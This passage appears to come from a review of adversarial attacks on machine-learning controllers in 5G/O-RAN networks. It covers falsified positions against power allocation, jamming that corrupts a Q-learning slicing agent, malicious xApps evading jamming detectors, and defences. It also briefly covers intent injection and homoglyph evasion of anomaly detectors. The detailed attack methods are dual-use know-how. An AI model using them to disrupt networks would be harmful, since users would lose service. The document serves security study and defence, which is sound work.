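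Mean squared error doesn't measure the effect on users. If a cell needs 100 units of capacity, forecasts of 60 and 140 have the same squared error, but providing 60 leaves 40 units of demand unserved, while providing 140 only wastes 40 units of capacity. Zheng and Li measured neither congestion nor waste. The practical harm depends on how the operator uses the forecasts and how much spare capacity it keeps.

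### Power allocation from falsified positions

A massive MIMO base station uses many antennas to serve several users at once on the same frequencies, aiming a beam at each. Power meant for one user also reaches the others as interference, so the right power level for each user depends on the levels for all the others. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, attack a neural network that sets these levels. They simulate four cells, each 250 metres square with 100 antennas and five users.

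A conventional algorithm maximises the product of all users' signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratios, with at most 500 milliwatts per cell. The product favours balanced allocations. For two users, ratios of 4 and 4 give a product of 16, while 7 and 1 give 7. The neural network is trained to reproduce the algorithm's allocations from only the positions of the 20 users.

The attacker shifts these positions slightly to raise the total power that the network assigns in one cell:

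x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the total power with respect to x).

The attack shifts each coordinate of a user's reported position by ε, so the position moves by √2 · ε, or about 14 cm when ε = 0.1 metres. The stronger version makes repeated, smaller shifts. An attempt succeeds if the total power exceeds 500 milliwatts.

The table gives success rates for a small neural network with about 7,000 weights and a large one with about 202,000. The training data came from two ways of aiming the beams. Maximal-ratio precoding maximises the signal at the intended user, and M-MMSE precoding also limits interference with other users.

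| Network and precoding | Shift | Attack | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, maximal-ratio | 42 cm | 46% | 2% |
| Small, maximal-ratio | 57 cm | 67% | 5% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 14 cm | 47% | 4% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 28 cm | 85% | 9% |
| Small, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 63% | 7% |
| Large, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 90% | 8% |

The large network imitated the conventional algorithm more accurately but was easier to attack. An attacker without access to the large network could compute shifts on the small one instead. With maximal-ratio precoding, 28 cm shifts computed this way succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 9% for random shifts. With M-MMSE precoding, both kinds of shift succeeded 9% of the time.

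Manoj and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter the positions by spoofing satellite navigation signals. That would be very difficult, since the attack shifts all 20 users' positions by precise distances in chosen directions. Ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, far more than a shift of 14 cm. An attacker who can edit the positions in the operator's database is more plausible.

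The success measure also treats a plan for 501 milliwatts the same as one for 1,000 milliwatts. Manoj and colleagues describe an infeasible plan as a complete collapse of the system, but they don't measure what users would lose if the base station reduced all the powers to fit the limit.

Later papers make the attack easier and also test defences. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) applies the same set of shifts to many inputs and reports success rates of up to 60% with access to the model and 40% without. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) studies adversarial training as a defence. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) instead places a second network in front of the power-allocation network to clean its input, so the operator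 doesn't have to retrain the original.

### Corrupting the reward in network slicing

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, attack a base station that learns from its successes and failures. Users request capacity for different services, and each request has a priority between 1 and 5. The base station has 11 resource blocks to assign, each a slice of a 10 MHz band. If a request succeeds, the base station receives a reward equal to the request's priority.

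The base station uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward from taking action a in state s, and updates it after each decision:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in that state. The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ for future rewards is 0.95.

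Suppose an assignment normally earns a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, its correct value is 3 + 0.95 = 3.95. If an attacker jams the assigned block, the request fails and the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated value falls to 3.95 + 0.1 · (0.95 − 3.95) = 3.65. After ten such failures it is about 2.0, so the base station ranks an alternative worth 2.5 above it. When the jamming stops, the estimate stays too low until the base station tries the first assignment again.

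The attacker doesn't have to access the base station's software or know its requests. It observes which blocks are free, chooses some to jam, and listens for the short messages that phones send after a failed transmission. It also uses Q-learning, with the number of these messages as its reward. Shi and colleagues compare it with an attacker that jams at random and a greedy one that considers only the immediate effect. The simulated attack lasts 10,000 slots, and the normal reward is 3.03 per slot. With up to five blocks jammed, the results after the attack were:

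| Attacker | Recovery time | Largest drop in average reward | Total reward counted as lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,038 slots | 2.71 | 1,410 |
| Greedy | 1,365 slots | 1.77 | 889 |
| Random | 1,202 slots | 2.27 | 1,141 |

The learning attacker cut the average reward by about 90%. The greedy attacker was too predictable, and the base station learned to work around it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage continues after the jamming stops, because the base station needs time to relearn. Their figures support this only weakly. They average the reward over the last 1,000 slots, so when the attack ends, the average still consists entirely of jammed slots. Even if the base station recovered instantly, the average would take 1,000 slots to rise in a straight line back to normal, and the total loss over those slots would be 500 times the largest drop. For the learning attacker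 this gives 2.714 × 500 = 1,357, or 96% of the reported loss, and for the other two attackers it gives more than 99%. Nearly all the loss counted as lasting damage therefore seems to come from jammed slots that were still in the average. A slot in this simulation lasts 0.23 milliseconds, so even the longest recovery takes less than half a second.

The harm could last longer in a system that updates less often. If a controller updated its table once a minute, the same number of updates would take more than a day, though this simulation doesn't show that such a system would need as many.

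Shi and colleagues tested several defences. The base station can stop updating its table when the average reward falls by 10%, or choose at random among assignments worth at least half as much as the best one, which makes it harder to predict. Phones can send their failure reports on a block that isn't jammed, where the attacker isn't listening. In a smaller simulation with five blocks, a combination of these defences reduced the total loss from 418 to 321 when the attacker could jam two blocks. When it could jam only one, the loss rose slightly, from 253 to 267.

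An attacker can also send fake requests to use up network capacity. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) finds that this works against slicing methods that don't use reinforcement learning as well as those that do, so replacing the learned model would not remove the problem.

### How data reach a model in O-RAN

In a traditional base station, one manufacturer's equipment collects the measurements and makes the decisions. O-RAN lets programs from other companies use the measurements and make decisions. Programs called xApps run on the near-real-time controller and make decisions in 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Those called rApps run on the non-real-time controller and take longer, often minutes or hours.

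Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, describe the path of the data to an xApp:

1. The base station records radio samples or performance measurements, such as throughput and signal quality.
2. It sends them to the near-real-time controller over a connection called the E2 interface.
3. Software on the controller processes the data and stores them in a database.
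4. The xApp reads the latest entry and makes a decision.
5. The controller sends a command based on this decision back to the base station.

Programs read and write the database through the Shared Data Layer. The database's contents depend on how the operator divides the base station's work among its components. In one common arrangement, the controller receives only performance measurements, so an attack on stored radio samples would not be possible.

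Several parties could alter the data on the way:

| Party | What it could alter |
|---|---|
| A nearby transmitter | The signal that the base station measures |
| A dishonest cell | The measurements it reports about itself |
| An intruder on the E2 interface | Reports and commands in transit |
| Another xApp or rApp | Stored data, if it has permission to write |
| An outside data supplier | Extra information that rApps use |
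| A software supplier | The program, its model or the training data |

In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a malicious cell falsifies its performance reports so that an xApp for traffic steering sends it more phones. The simulation covers every step from the false report to the command that moves a phone to another cell. The attack uses HopSkipJump, a method that needs only the model's decisions, not its gradients. An earlier threat analysis, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022), also demonstrated an attack on traffic steering. Passwords and certificates don't prevent such attacks, because the cell is supposed to report its own measurements.

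### Attacks on an xApp in a radio testbed

An xApp on the same controller can change the data more directly. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) examined a malicious xApp that alters another xApp's stored input. The network in that study was simulated, according to Chiejina and colleagues. They then built a small LTE/5G testbed with a base station, a phone, a jammer and a controller. The testbed used real radio signals, and the malicious xApp changed the data after it had reached the database.

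The target xApp detects jamming. One version uses spectrograms, images of a signal's power over time and frequency, and the other uses four performance measurements from 15 successive periods. If the xApp detects no jammer, the base station uses the fastest modulation and coding; otherwise it adapts to the worse conditions.

The attacker knows the model and uses gradient methods to make jammed signals look clean, so that the base station keeps sending at the fastest setting. At the highest attack strength, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram version of the model and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the other version. Random guessing between the two answers would be right about half the time, so accuracy this low means the attacker could control almost every decision.

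Chiejina and colleagues report that the wrong decisions reduced throughput and raised the share of data blocks received with errors. To illustrate how large such an effect could be, suppose that under jamming, 64-QAM carries six bits per symbol but loses 90% of its blocks, while QPSK carries two bits and loses 10%. 64-QAM would then deliver 0.6 bits per symbol and QPSK 1.8, so choosing 64-QAM over QPSK would cut throughput by two thirds.

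This harm depends on the testbed's control rule. A base station that always adjusted its modulation and coding to the errors it observed would lower its data rate when a jammer appeared, whatever the xApp reported.

Their defence is distillation. They train one network, the teacher, and then train a second network of the same design, the student, to imitate the teacher's scores. The teacher's scores are

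P_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the raw output for label i and T is called the temperature. With raw outputs of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives scores of 0.98 and 0.02, while a temperature of 20 gives 0.55 and 0.45. These softer scores tell the student how close the teacher considers the alternatives. Distillation restored accuracy under attack to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance measurements. It did better than adversarial training, but they generated the examples for that training with a fifth of the highest attack strength, which makes the comparison less convincing.

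A later study that shares one of the authors casts doubt on the defence. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who doesn't know the model but can observe its inputs and decisions. The attacker trains several substitute models on these observations and keeps the one that best predicts the target's decisions. The study reports that these attacks work despite distillation and adversarial training. One possible reason is that distillation can make a network's gradients too small to be useful without moving its decision boundary much. An attacker who computes gradients on a substitute doesn't need the target's gradients.

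The attacker also has little time. An xApp may have to decide within 10 milliseconds, and computing a new perturbation for each input can take too long. A universal perturbation is ready in advance but less effective. The table gives the target's accuracy in their main experiment, with perturbations computed by the single-step gradient method on two of the substitutes:

| Attack strength | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
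|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Base" substitute, new perturbation each time | 54.8% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| "Base" substitute, universal | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.9% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| ResNet substitute, new perturbation each time | 79.0% | 70.7% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet substitute, universal | 99.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |

At a strength of 0.1, the better of Gajjar and colleagues' two universal perturbations leaves the target 90% accurate, whereas Chiejina and colleagues' white-box attack reduced accuracy to zero. For universal perturbations, these results don't support Gajjar and colleagues' claim that their attacks are about as effective as earlier white-box ones. Universal perturbations based on other gradient methods may do better.

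The time limit matters much less for rApps. Gajjar and colleagues also used an emulator, instead of real radios, to attack an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. A targeted attack could make it switch off all the extra cells at the busiest time of day. Users could then lose service for minutes or hours, until the rApp makes its next decision.

### Safety limits, fallbacks and access control

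An operator can check an allocation before using it, which is harder to do with a classifier's label. In the toy case, the plan of 0.4 and 0.8 watts exceeds the power limit by 20%. Dividing both powers by 1.2 gives 0.33 and 0.67 watts. The weaker user then receives 0.167 watts instead of 0.2, a loss of only 0.8 dB. The same scaling would bring every infeasible plan in Manoj and colleagues' experiment within the limit, although some users might still get too little power.

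The swapped plan of 0.8 and 0.2 watts passes this check because it adds up to one watt. A second rule could require that every user receive at least 0.1 watts. But the operator needs the channel gains to apply that rule, and an attacker who has falsified the model's input may have falsified those too. It would be safer to check the results, such as how many data blocks each phone receives, because those measurements come from another source.

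Operators can also fall back on a conventional algorithm. For power allocation, the algorithm that produced the neural network's training data can serve, though it runs more slowly. The operator also has to decide when to switch. If the operator switches when performance falls by 10%, an attacker can keep the loss at 9%, or cause larger losses on purpose to keep the network on the slower algorithm. A fallback also helps little against false sensing or fake requests, which would mislead many conventional algorithms too.

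Access control addresses malicious xApps more directly. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the O-RAN Alliance's security specification requires the near-real-time controller to authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the Shared Data Layer. The xApp needs a certificate signed by the operator and an encrypted connection. Its role limits what it can read and write, and similar rules apply to rApps. If only the software that collects measurements could write them to the database, the attack on the jamming detector would fail.

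However, products may not meet these requirements. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) cites a study by the alliance's security group that found no robust authentication or authorisation for databases, including the Shared Data Layer. The paper describes a malicious xApp that replaces letters in stored network messages with similar-looking ones from other alphabets, so an anomaly detector receives different characters even though the words look the same to a person. Software could undo this particular change by converting the letters back before analysis.

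An authenticated program can also be malicious. Gajjar and colleagues warn that harmful code may stay inactive during approval, and that most controllers don't monitor what a program does afterwards. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes a security subsystem in the controller meant to contain malicious xApps. It also describes xApps that detect jamming and floods of signalling messages.

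Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* covers research on systems in which software turns an operator's stated goals into network settings. An attacker with a stolen access key can submit harmful goals that look like routine updates. The researchers tested detectors on 1,100 requests they had written themselves, partly with a language model. A detector trained on labelled examples caught between 75% and 96% of the sequences that contained a harmful request. The study didn't test how the harmful requests would affect a network.

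Encrypting the E2 interface protects data in transit, but it uses capacity and takes time. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) reports that IPsec, one standard method, adds 57 bytes to each packet. That increases the size of a 100-byte packet by 57% and a 1,400-byte packet by about 4%.

An attacker with enough access to alter a model's input may be able to disrupt the network without fooling the model. Gajjar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which approved xApps interfered with scheduling directly. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* describes an attack that uses weaknesses in the controller to send users' traffic to a dead end. The main advantage of a subtle perturbation over these direct attacks is that the resulting mistakes look like the model's ordinary errors.

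### Official warnings and known incidents

In April 2026, an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) presented a report that included AI among the security risks of 6G. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the council warned that attackers could manipulate algorithms and that AI could make biased decisions or cause failures across a system. It also listed compromised components from suppliers and the difficulty of detecting threats in complex networks as risks. Brian Daly of AT&T, who took part in the work, said that security problems must be solved before deployment. The article doesn't mention any actual attacks.

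Chiejina and colleagues report that the O-RAN Alliance's security group lists altered training and input data among the threats to xApps, along with copied or modified models and leaks from the controller's database. 3GPP's encryption and authorisation rules for shared training don't address false data from an authorised participant.

There appears to be no public record of an attack on a learned allocation model in an operating mobile network. The incidents that Gajjar and colleagues cite did not involve misleading a model. A configuration error at Virgin Media O2 in the UK exposed the locations of phones. Intruders at the Japanese company NTT Com gained access to information from nearly 18,000 organisations, and malware at South Korea's SK Telecom led to the leak of almost 27 million user records. These cases show that outsiders can get into operators' systems, which some of the attacks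 on O-RAN require.

The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A small loss of throughput from an attack could look like congestion or poor reception, and an operator that doesn't record its models' inputs would struggle to find the cause. Operators also publish little about which learned models they use, so outsiders can't tell how many targets exist.
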